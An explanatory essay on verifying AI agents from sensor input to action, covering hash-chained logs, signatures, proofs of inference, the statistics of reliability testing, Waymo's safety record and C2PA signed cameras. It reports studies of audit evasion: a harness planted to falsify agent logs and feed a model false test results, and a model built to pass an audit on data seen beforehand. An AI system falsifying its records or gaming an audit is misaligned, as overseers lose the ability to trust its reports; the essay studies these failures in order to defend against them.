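# Verifying AI agents from captured data to final action before trusting them with high-stakes decisions

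## The steps from sensor to action, and what can be checked at each

An AI agent is software in which a machine-learning model chooses actions and other code carries them out, by calling tools, sending messages, moving money or driving a machine. Several steps lie between the input data and the final effect. Different companies often run those steps on different hardware, and an outsider normally sees only the input and the effect. *Verifiability* means that an outsider can check a claim about the system from evidence, without taking the operator's word. Financial auditors have long wanted to check company accounts this way, and cryptographers have worked on the mathematics of such checks since the 1980s. Applying either approach to AI agents is recent, and much of the work is unfinished.

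It helps to distinguish whether a system did what its operator says it did from whether what it did was right. For example, a bank's agent could send money to the wrong person and leave flawless evidence of the transfer.

### One night, four claims

A person with diabetes wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. At 03:12 the sensor reads 62 mg/dL, below the 70 that clinicians usually use as the threshold for low glucose. A model uses the reading to decide to suspend insulin. A controller turns that decision into a command and sends it, and the pump reports that it stopped. The *pipeline* is this whole path, from captured data through model inference (running a trained model on new input) and a command to an effect in the world.

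Suppose the person wakes up in hospital and an investigator wants to know what happened. There are four claims to check:

1. The input is authentic. This sensor produced the 62, and nobody changed it on the way.
2. The stated model computed the output from it. The version that the regulator approved turned that reading into "suspend", and not some older or cheaper one.
3. The rules permitted the command, and it followed from the output.
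4. The actuator carried it out. An actuator is the component that executes a command, here the pump's motor, and the claim is that the motor really stopped.

Good evidence that one step is sound provides little evidence about the next. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a provider can secretly serve a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the one it advertises. Verifying that a glucose reading is authentic would not reveal this substitution.

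Two further properties apply to all four claims. The first is *freshness*, which means that a record belongs to this event and is not a replay of an old one. If an attacker captured a genuine reading of 62 last Tuesday and feeds it to the controller tonight, the reading is authentic but a week old. The usual defence is for the controller to send the sensor a random number and require it in the signed reply, or for both sides to keep a counter that only goes up.

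*Completeness* means that nothing relevant is missing from the record. People confuse it with integrity, which means only that nobody has altered what the record contains, even if entries are missing.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) studied how to attack robots that take instructions through a language model. In the pipeline it analysed, no component kept signed, protected logs of the commands, plans, prompts or sensor data passing through it, and the camera frames lacked signed timestamps. After an accident, an investigator could not tell whether an unsafe movement came from a bad instruction, a bad plan, a bad sensor reading or interference on the network.

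### The basic tools

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a public function computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change, such as 62 to 63, gives a hash that looks unrelated. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

A *digital signature* is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true or that the signer was authorized to have the key.

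A *commitment* is a value computed from data that must reveal nothing about the data and prevent its maker from later passing off different data as the original. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) writes it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the data and ρ is a random number. The random number matters when m has few possible values. There are only a few hundred plausible glucose readings, so without ρ anyone could hash them all and recognise the hash of 62. For a pump maker, it is more useful to commit to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The maker publishes the commitment when the model passes an audit, and patients can then hold the maker to that model without seeing the weights.

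A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement might be that the prover holds weights that match the published commitment, and that these weights give the output "suspend" on the input 62. Such proofs exist for neural networks, but they are slow to make. One figure that Xia and colleagues report is close to 15 minutes for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

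A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is an isolated area of a processor meant to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Running a computation in a TEE is far faster than producing a proof of it, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the quality of the chip's design.

An *attestation* is a statement of which software is running on a machine, signed with a key held in hardware. Designs for AI extend this to individual answers. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a security chip signs a certificate containing the time, the device's identity, and separate hashes of the query, the response and the model's weights.

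*Re-execution* is a simple check in which someone else runs the same model on the same input and compares the outputs. This may be enough for a small dosing model, provided the maker shares the weights, but it gets harder as models get larger. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) note that customers cannot rerun large hosted models locally, and propose spot checks on a committed trace of the computation instead.

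The last item is the *tamper-evident log*, a record that lets an outsider detect later changes or deletions, usually because each entry contains a hash of the previous one.

### The night as four linked records

Written as such a log, the example looks like this. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters; real ones run to 64.

| No. | Writer | Contents | Hash of previous record | Own hash |
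|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor | 03:12:05, glucose 62 mg/dL | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | Model host | 03:12:06, model version 3.1, output "suspend" | a41f | 5c90 |
| 3 | Controller | 03:12:06, low-glucose rule applies, command "stop delivery" | 5c90 | e2b7 |
| 4 | Pump | 03:12:08, delivery stopped | e2b7 | 18d3 |

Each record's own hash covers the previous hash, the record's number and its contents:

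hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

where H is the hash function, mᵢ stands for the contents and ‖ means "joined to". *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, builds its audit log this way. The fixed starting word comes from the small demonstration logger in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), whose checking function replays the chain from the top and reports the first entry that does not match.

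Suppose someone changes 62 to 162 so that the suspension looks like a mistake. The checker recomputes the hash of record 1 and gets, say, 90bd, but the log has a41f. If the forger also overwrites the stored hash, record 2 still contains a41f, so the mismatch appears there instead. To hide the change, the forger has to rewrite every later record.

Whoever controls the log can do that easily. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, reports that an administrator can recompute its log's chain from any point or cut it short. Cutting it short goes undetected because the records before the cut still form a valid chain. If record 4 is deleted, the first three still verify, and nothing in the log shows that the pump responded.

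The remedy is to give the newest hash and the number of entries to someone else as the log grows. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists established ways to do this, including trusted timestamps and the public append-only logs already used for website certificates. A log kept inside the operator's own domain may reveal tampering, but one still has to trust the operator. It also helps if the sensor, the controller and the pump each sign their own records with separate keys, because a forger who controls the database then still needs the sensor's key to change the 62.

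### What an intact chain leaves out

Something can still have gone wrong that night in at least three ways, even if nobody tampered with the records, all four pass verification, the signatures are valid and an outside party holds the last hash.

The sensor may have drifted. If the person's real glucose was 140 but the sensor read and signed 62, every later step could work correctly on a wrong number. Cryptography protects a reading only from the moment it is signed, so catching an earlier error requires calibration or a second sensor.

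An event may also go unrecorded. Suppose the pump delivered two units at 03:40 and the log has no record of it. Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that sealing the log cannot solve this problem. They compare two possible nights, one when the pump stayed off and one when it delivered the two units unrecorded. The log is the same for both, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. If that verdict is "the pump stayed off", it is wrong about the second night, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the last hash don't help, because they protect only the entries that were written, and the missing event did not change those.

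An independent record helps, meaning one written by someone the audited party does not control. Even then, a claim is easier to refute than to support. An auditor can refute "every action had approval" with one authenticated action and a complete list of approvals that does not include it. To support the same claim, the auditor needs independent records that would have caught any exception. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an invented firm whose agent sends email. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external messages with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The gateway's record exposes the gap, but the auditor cannot determine whether the agent sent the fourth message, because people share the account and the gateway did not record which program sent it.

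*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this problem arises in practice. It examines the *harness*, the code that runs an agent, calls its tools and writes its log. The researchers made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28. They then audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They also found omissions they had not staged. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, saved records that looked complete and orderly but lacked tool calls the model had made.

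The fix was a separate ledger, kept outside the harness, that logged the harness's traffic with the model and the processes it started. Comparing the ledger with the harness's own record in both directions, under rules fixed before the runs, exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations. The check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. When the harness told the model that a failing test had passed, the false line also appeared in the ledger's log of model traffic, and only the log of processes revealed it. Record 4 has the same problem because it is the pump's own report that it stopped. A flow meter or the reservoir level would provide a separate record.

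In these experiments, an attacker who knew the checking rules could not get newly written text past them, but copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record worked 35 times out of 35, because the check tested only whether the sentence had ever occurred. This is an old trick known as a replay, and the repair was a freshness rule that counts each witnessed item only once. The experiments covered only coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes. The design also assumes an honest operator, though for one set of runs the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly.

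Some builders don't try to ensure that logs are complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors agents' logs on a blockchain, guarantees the integrity and order of the events it receives but lists completeness as a non-goal. That is a fair engineering choice, as long as buyers understand that a tamper-evident log can still be missing events.

The last of the three is a bad decision that was computed correctly. For example, the person may have just eaten and already been recovering, in which case a better model would have kept the insulin on. A proof that the approved model computed "suspend" from 62 would be valid but would not help the patient. Three neighbouring fields are relevant here, but each differs from verifiability.

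Verifiability is the ability to check that a model gave a particular output. Explaining why it gave that output is a separate task, called explainability. *ProvenAI* (2026), a tool for tracing which documents shape a model's answers, shows that citations may not explain an answer even when they are all real and every document in the pipeline is authentic, because uncited passages may have shaped it.

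*Testing* means running the system on sample inputs and counting errors. A cryptographic proof can show that a test was run as described, but it can hardly show that the test was a good one. Luck and colleagues built a model that provably scored over 99% on audit data its maker had seen in advance, but under 30% on fresh samples of the same kind.

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers. For example, it can show that a controller never orders more than a set dose per hour. It does not show that the verified program was the one running when a particular dose was ordered.

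### The model's own history

The four records cover three seconds. Record 2 identifies a model, and a commitment can fix which one, but neither shows what data the model was trained on or whether the training went as described.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes what it would take to cover that history as well. It divides a model's life into six stages: raw data, the preparation of training data, training, evaluation, inference, and unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a finished model). Each stage has its own proof, which takes the previous stage's commitments as input. This is the same idea as the four linked records, with proofs of computation as the links. For example, the proof of training starts from the commitment to the training set and ends in a commitment to the weights, which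 the proof of inference then uses.

Proving each stage separately lets each use a proof system that suits it. A single proof would have to cover work that different organisations do, sometimes years apart, and a change to any stage would mean proving everything again. It would also force one proof system onto very different computations. Measurements by Xia and colleagues suggest this would be inefficient, because the largest computational burden changes with the proof system and the length of the input, so a method that suits one stage may suit another badly. Proving one step of even a light form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times longer than the step itself.

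The checks at each step also have to connect, and Balan, Learney and Wood found two places where they did not. The first is between raw data and training data. A signature on a photograph or sensor reading covers the original file, but training sets are made by filtering, cropping, merging and relabelling, which loses the link back to the signed originals. The second is between the proof of training and the proof of inference. Researchers developed the two separately, with different commitments and different ways of representing numbers, so the weights at the end of one proof are not automatically the weights at the start of the other. Such gaps are easy to overlook. In the reworked code of one inference prover that Xia and colleagues timed, nothing tied the weight values to the claim, and a proof still verified after someone changed only the weights.

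In 2025 the three knew of no full implementation of their framework, and there still appears to be none, although several projects have built parts of it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) partly closes the gap on the data side by binding proofs of fine-tuning to the data's provenance (its documented origin and every change since) and to a stated policy on its use. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves which dataset a language model is tied to, but not that the training was done correctly. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) builds zero-knowledge proofs into the routine software process around a model, so that a company can show compliance without revealing its files. *AIBoMGen* (2026) takes a less demanding approach that doesn't use zero-knowledge proofs. It runs the training job on its own platform and issues signed hashes of the inputs and outputs, which works for anyone willing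 to trust the platform.

Overviews from 2026 still describe separate parts of the path from sensor to action. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that researchers are beginning to formalise and prototype proofs of training. Xia and colleagues sort existing systems into inference, training and audit, each with its own provers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sells proofs of inference, and rated the technique "Requires R&D".

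Even a complete implementation of the framework would stop at the model's output. It would cover two of the four claims about the night, that the input was authentic and that the stated model was used. Other methods would have to check that the command was permitted and that the pump worked. *ZK-SenseLM* (2025) may be the closest thing to a proof that runs from sensor to action. It describes a design for systems that detect people or movement from disturbances in wireless signals. Each proposed action, such as raising an alarm, comes with a proof that a registered model derived it from the sensed data within a set time window. A site controller checks the proof before it acts. However, the design assumes that the sensing node follows the protocol, and the proof is finished before the action takes place, so someone has to record separately whether the alarm sounded.

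## Why verification is demanded before trust, and who disagrees

Proofs and sealed logs cost money and slow a system down, so anyone who wants to make them compulsory needs an argument. The usual one runs in four steps:

1. Errors in high-stakes work cannot be undone.
2. Testing alone cannot show that failures are as rare as such work requires.
3. Operators have reasons to misreport what their systems do.
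4. So outsiders need evidence they can check before anyone gives an AI agent authority over lives or critical functions.

Legislators have begun to write into law versions of the requirement that AI agents be verified before they are trusted with high-stakes decisions. Some philosophers of medicine would reject this requirement, and the safety record of driverless cars looks at first like a counterexample. The premises behind the requirement vary in strength and don't all support the same conclusion.

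### Errors that cannot be undone

The premise that an agent's mistakes can't be undone fits some uses much better than others. Nobody can take back an insulin overdose or a collision, but banks can often recall a mistaken payment.

Refusing to delegate can also do permanent harm. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, reports 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013 and attributes more than 90% of crashes to human error. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, every year spent waiting for better evidence means more deaths. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, similarly argue that human surgeons have a high enough failure rate that even a moderately dependable robot would often lower the risk.

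Irreversible harm is therefore not always a reason to wait. It does rule out learning by trial and error where one error would be catastrophic, so a lot depends on how much people can know in advance.

### How long a test would have to run

Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

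Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it does get through n hours, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Running for 3,000 hours without a failure supports a claim of less than one failure per thousand hours. To support a claim of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the system has to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 342,000 years on one machine.

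In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. The wait is 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts from a prior belief and updates it. If the observer has no initial opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours thus give an even chance of another thousand. An observer who needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe before testing that the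 system will last that long.

Fixing bugs during testing has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total running time rose nearly twelvefold. The common bugs turn up early, which leaves the rare ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out seems to be another long run without failures.

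Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and choose the output by majority vote. If the versions failed independently, they would hardly ever fail together. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify that assumption at such low failure rates. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separate versions did improve reliability, but by much less than independence would predict, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. The same problem presumably affects designs in which one AI model checks another, especially if both were trained on similar data.

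Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make decisions slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing, but one with a single input an hour needs 32 years and one with a single input a day needs 16 months. They set this exception aside because it does not apply to flight controls, but it does apply to many AI agents. An agent that sets a daily dose or decides on loan applications makes few decisions, and testers can run millions of cases on many machines at once.

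Someone still has to know the right answer to each test case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a newsletter retrospective on their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the answer key could be trusted. They also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise holds that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

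Mass production is another way to collect the hours. A million pumps would run for 3 billion hours in about four months, but a million people would be wearing them before those hours had been collected.

Kalra and Paddock apply the same reasoning to road deaths per mile. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would support a comparable claim about injuries.

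Ordinary testing is therefore not enough to rule out catastrophic failures in fast, complex systems. It can be enough for more frequent harms or a less demanding target. A target of one failure per 10,000 hours requires only 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 machines can complete in less than two weeks.

Regulators have sometimes approved systems without full verification. *Design for validation*, a paper on flight-critical computers, reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital controls to fly, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. Airliners went on to build a very good safety record, but nobody had that record to rely on when the A320 entered service. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry still has little hard evidence that its recommended practices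 work.

### What verification adds to a test

Verifying the pipeline can show that the machine in use is running the model that was tested, but it does not shorten any of these tests. A proof that the approved model computed "suspend" from a reading of 62 does not establish how often the model fails.

Suppose a dosing model goes through 3 million hours of trials without a dangerous error, which gives an upper bound of one such error per million hours. The bound applies only to those weights in that kind of use. If the maker later swaps in a cheaper model, or even fixes a bug, the bound may no longer hold. A hospital can check that its pumps still use the same model if it has a commitment to the weights from the trial and an attestation or proof for each later run.

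The record of the trial also has to be complete. Suppose the maker left out the only dangerous error. Counting it raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74, so the true bound is about 1.6 per million hours.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's defence of the RAND calculation. Strigini defends it on the condition that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Pipeline verification can check whether the system has changed. To check whether its use has changed, an auditor could use authentic input records to compare the pump's current patients with those in the trial, but would still have to judge whether the two groups are similar enough.

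A company that cannot show a rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing cannot show it by verifying the pipeline either. So the limits of testing are a better argument for demanding proofs of safety, or for giving the agent less authority, for instance by putting a small verified checker between the model and the pump, than for verifying the pipeline. The case for a verifiable pipeline depends mostly on whether outsiders can trust what the operator tells them.

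### Reasons to misreport

An agent's operator usually keeps the logs, pays for the tests and loses business if the results are bad. It can also save money by quietly swapping in a smaller model. Some companies have misreported, including Cruise, a robotaxi company that admitted in 2024 to filing a false report about a crash.

Operators also have reasons to be honest, including the risk of fines, lawsuits and losing their licences. Most may well report accurately, but outsiders often can't tell which ones do, and operators sometimes don't have to disclose what an outsider would need to check.

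In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared driverless cars with human drivers but could calculate a meaningful crash rate only for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, American companies have to report crashes but generally not the miles their cars drive, and only Waymo had volunteered its mileage. The institute also counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving those of Zoox, another robotaxi company, that police would probably have recorded if a human had been driving. Without those companies' mileage, outsiders can't tell whether these counts are high.

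### What the advocates ask for

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) is the best-known statement of the demand for verification. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can assess using evidence and argument. Its examples include a regulator who wants to trace the steps that led to an autonomous vehicle accident and a developer who wants to know whether its competitors are cutting corners. It recommends institutional, software and hardware measures, including outside audits, payments to people who find safety problems, secure chips, and audit trails for safety-critical systems. It presents these as ways for developers to earn trust, and does not say that every system must have all of them before it is used.

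In *The Importance of Full-Stack Openness and Verifiability* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, goes further and argues that people should be able to verify every layer of a device, down to the hardware. He worries that health, money and government increasingly depend on devices whose behavior users cannot see. Publishing the source code is not enough, he argues, if nobody can check that the device runs that code on a trustworthy chip. He accepts that this would reduce performance and is unrealistic for everything at once, so he proposes starting where security matters most.

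Inference Labs, which develops cryptographic proofs for AI, argues for verifying AI at airports in a 2025 white paper, *When AI Systems Collide*. Entrepreneur Middle East's *What Happens When AI at Airports Fails?*, a promotional article about the company's work, opens with an autonomous luggage loader hitting a Boeing 777 after a single corrupted command. Nobody can prove who is at fault, because the records are behind the vendor's firewall and the vendor can change them. The proposed remedy is "auditable autonomy", in which every AI decision comes with a cryptographic proof that it followed approved rules and that nobody tampered with it.

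The company sells such proofs, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the problem it describes is real, since airports combine systems from many vendors, each with its own logs. The article overstates what the proofs can do when it offers "actual proof that the model made the right call." The loader could run the approved model, satisfy every written rule and still hit the aircraft if its position sensor gave a wrong reading.

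Some advocates go much further and want proof that the system is safe. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI should run only on hardware and software that carry mathematical proofs of compliance with human requirements. Such proofs are hard to find, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find them. Checking a proof is much easier and takes only a small, simple program, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it.

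*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a general framework with three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a bound on the chance of a harmful overdose. This would directly address the limits of testing, because a proof can cover cases that testers never try.

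### Whether a good record is enough

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine has never required an understanding of how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder with only a partial idea of why it helps. He thinks that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful evidence that something works matters more than an explanation. He wants regulators to require such evidence for medical AI and to restrict each system to the tasks it has been shown to perform well.

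London argues against demanding explanations, so most of what he says is compatible with a verifiable pipeline. A hospital can check that its pump runs the model from the trial without anyone understanding why the model works. His view is harder to reconcile with that of people who would keep a well-tested system out of use until someone can inspect its workings. Their best reply is that he assumes the evidence is sound. Patients can rely on a drug trial partly because people other than the manufacturer can examine the data and the pharmacy can check that the pills are the ones from the trial.

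Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a related view, *computational reliabilism*, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* They hold that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm reliably gives trustworthy results, even if nobody can follow its steps. Evidence of reliability can come from formal checks of the software, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that being justified in believing a result does not settle what the doctor ought to do with it.

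An outsider usually learns about these things from the developer, and so has to rely on the developer to report them honestly. Luck and colleagues built a model to pass an audit on data its maker had already seen, which shows how an impressive test result can mislead. How reliable a system must be also depends on its use. A diagnostic program that is right "most of the time" may greatly help a doctor who reviews its results, but an automatic pump needs a much lower failure rate, which takes many more tests to demonstrate.

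Outside medicine, Waymo is probably the best case for relying on a track record. The public cannot inspect its driving software, and the evidence for its safety does not depend on cryptographic proofs of what the software computed. The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), used police records to estimate how often human drivers crash in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the study covered 56.7 million driverless miles and that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Suspected serious injuries were down by 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

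In newer figures, Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over 220.6 million miles to March 2026, or about 3 instead of about 50. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo's next update reaches 271 million miles to the end of June, with a reduction of 95%.

The IIHS study is the best answer to the objection that these are the company's own numbers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% lower. The result varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

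Some critics say that it is easy to beat an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Insurance claims help answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars with modern safety aids. Infobae also reports a different complaint from Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who says that company dashboards full of totals can work as public relations and play down unusual failures. Detailed records of individual incidents might address his concern, but more miles would not.

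The evidence on injuries is strong, but there isn't yet enough evidence on deaths. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, over which there would be about three deaths at the human rate that Kalra and Paddock use. That is almost their threshold of 275 million miles, but the threshold assumes no deaths. An Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. This death counts because the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, and it raises the threshold to about 435 million miles. At its pace in the spring of 2026, the fleet could pass that within a year if there are no more deaths. The comparison is rough because the benchmark covers all American roads, while Waymo's miles are mostly on city streets.

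The system also keeps changing. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, miles driven before such a repair are weaker evidence about the repaired version.

Waymo's record seems to refute the claim that nobody should rely on an AI system until cryptography covers its whole pipeline. It is much less of a problem for people who ask only for checkable evidence, because outsiders could check a good deal of Waymo's. The law required the crash reports, police and insurers kept their own records, and Waymo chose to publish its mileage. Most of that evidence, however, comes from cars that were already carrying passengers. Anyone who wants verification before delegation has to say what would have been enough to allow the first cars on the road. A sensible answer may be a small fleet on limited roads, with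 outsiders keeping records from the first day. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, said in Infobae that current data collection is too poor to monitor a large expansion.

### Whether a proof can cover the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects to the demand for proofs of safety. A proof is about symbols, so a proof about a physical system is about a model of that system. For a patient on an insulin pump, the model would need to describe how the patient's body responds to food, exercise and illness, and include accurate data about the patient's present state. Dickson doubts that anyone can get models and data good enough for strong guarantees about the AI risks that matter most. He adds that a physical device would need continual inspection for a guarantee to keep holding, because parts wear out and people tamper with them.

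Littlewood and Strigini made much the same point in 1993. Engineers in other fields deal with the gap between model and reality by adding a safety margin, for example by using a beam that can carry several times the expected load. Software has no obvious equivalent, because a small change in the input can cause a completely different output.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are only as good as the world model. They propose making the model explicit, so that experts can criticise it, and having it cover a range of possible worlds to represent uncertainty. A model of the pump patient could include every rate of insulin absorption that doctors consider possible, and the proof would then have to hold for all of them. This is a fair reply where people understand the range well, but it is weaker where the danger comes from something nobody thought to model. Widening the range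 also means that doing nothing will more often be the only provably safe action, and that can harm a patient too.

How much this matters depends on the size of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini expected that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem. Since then, researchers have verified a compiler and the core of an operating system. A rule that caps the hourly dose is far simpler than either, and a proof that the controller enforces it is well within reach. The proof has to assume that the cap is low enough for a particular patient, which is a medical question.

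## Signed cameras and the origin of the input

The first of the four claims about the night with the insulin pump was that the input was authentic. Camera makers have done a lot to let outsiders check such a claim, because newsrooms want to know whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator. An AI agent that settles insurance claims from photographs needs the same check.

Most signing cameras follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its signed records are publicly called Content Credentials.

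### How a camera signs a picture

The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses a photograph as its first example. In outline, the process runs like this:

1. The camera holds a secret signing key, ideally in a protected chip that never releases it. It also holds a *certificate*, a signed statement from a certificate authority that identifies the owner of the matching public key.
2. The photographer takes a picture, and the camera hashes the resulting file.
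3. The camera writes a set of *assertions*, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the settings. The hash of the file is one of them.
4. The camera hashes each assertion, lists these hashes in a short record that C2PA calls the claim, and signs that record.
5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a *manifest* and embeds this in the picture file. An outside time-stamping service can add a signed time.
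6. The recipient's software, called a *validator*, checks the signature with the public key. It follows the chain of certificates up to an authority on a list it trusts, and then recomputes the hashes.

If a forger changes one pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If the forger then corrects the assertion, the assertion no longer matches the claim. Correcting the claim breaks the signature, which the forger cannot replace without the key.

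The hash of the file is a *hard binding*, because it ties the manifest to exactly one file. It can't cover every byte, since the manifest sits inside the file and cannot contain its own hash. The camera therefore lists an *exclusion range*, the bytes that the validator should skip. Google's Pixel 10 Pro also puts the picture's location in this range. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in one such picture, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning.

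Under version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, the signer vouches only for the assertions it lists as its own. If location coordinates are in the file's ordinary metadata, the hash protects them from later changes, but the signer has not asserted that they are correct.

The time of capture has a similar weakness. In the system that Canon planned to roll out to news organisations from May 2026, it comes from the camera's clock, and Canon does not guarantee that the clock is correct. An outside time-stamp is better evidence, but it shows when the picture was signed, not when it was taken. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that someone can replace the time-stamp unnoticed, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.

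A hard binding breaks when a website recompresses a picture, even if the result looks identical, and many platforms strip the manifest. C2PA addresses this with a *soft binding*, which is either a fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance or an invisible watermark. A validator can use it to find a copy of the manifest in an online repository. Because fingerprints are not unique, C2PA does not let a soft binding replace a hard one. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that an attacker can craft a picture that matches another picture's fingerprint and inherits its history.

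Few pictures carry C2PA manifests yet. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a monitoring page from a standards body for the news industry, counted 15 manifests in 6,845 images by July 2026. An agent can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing manifest on a picture from the web. But if an operator chooses the cameras, its agent can reject unsigned pictures.

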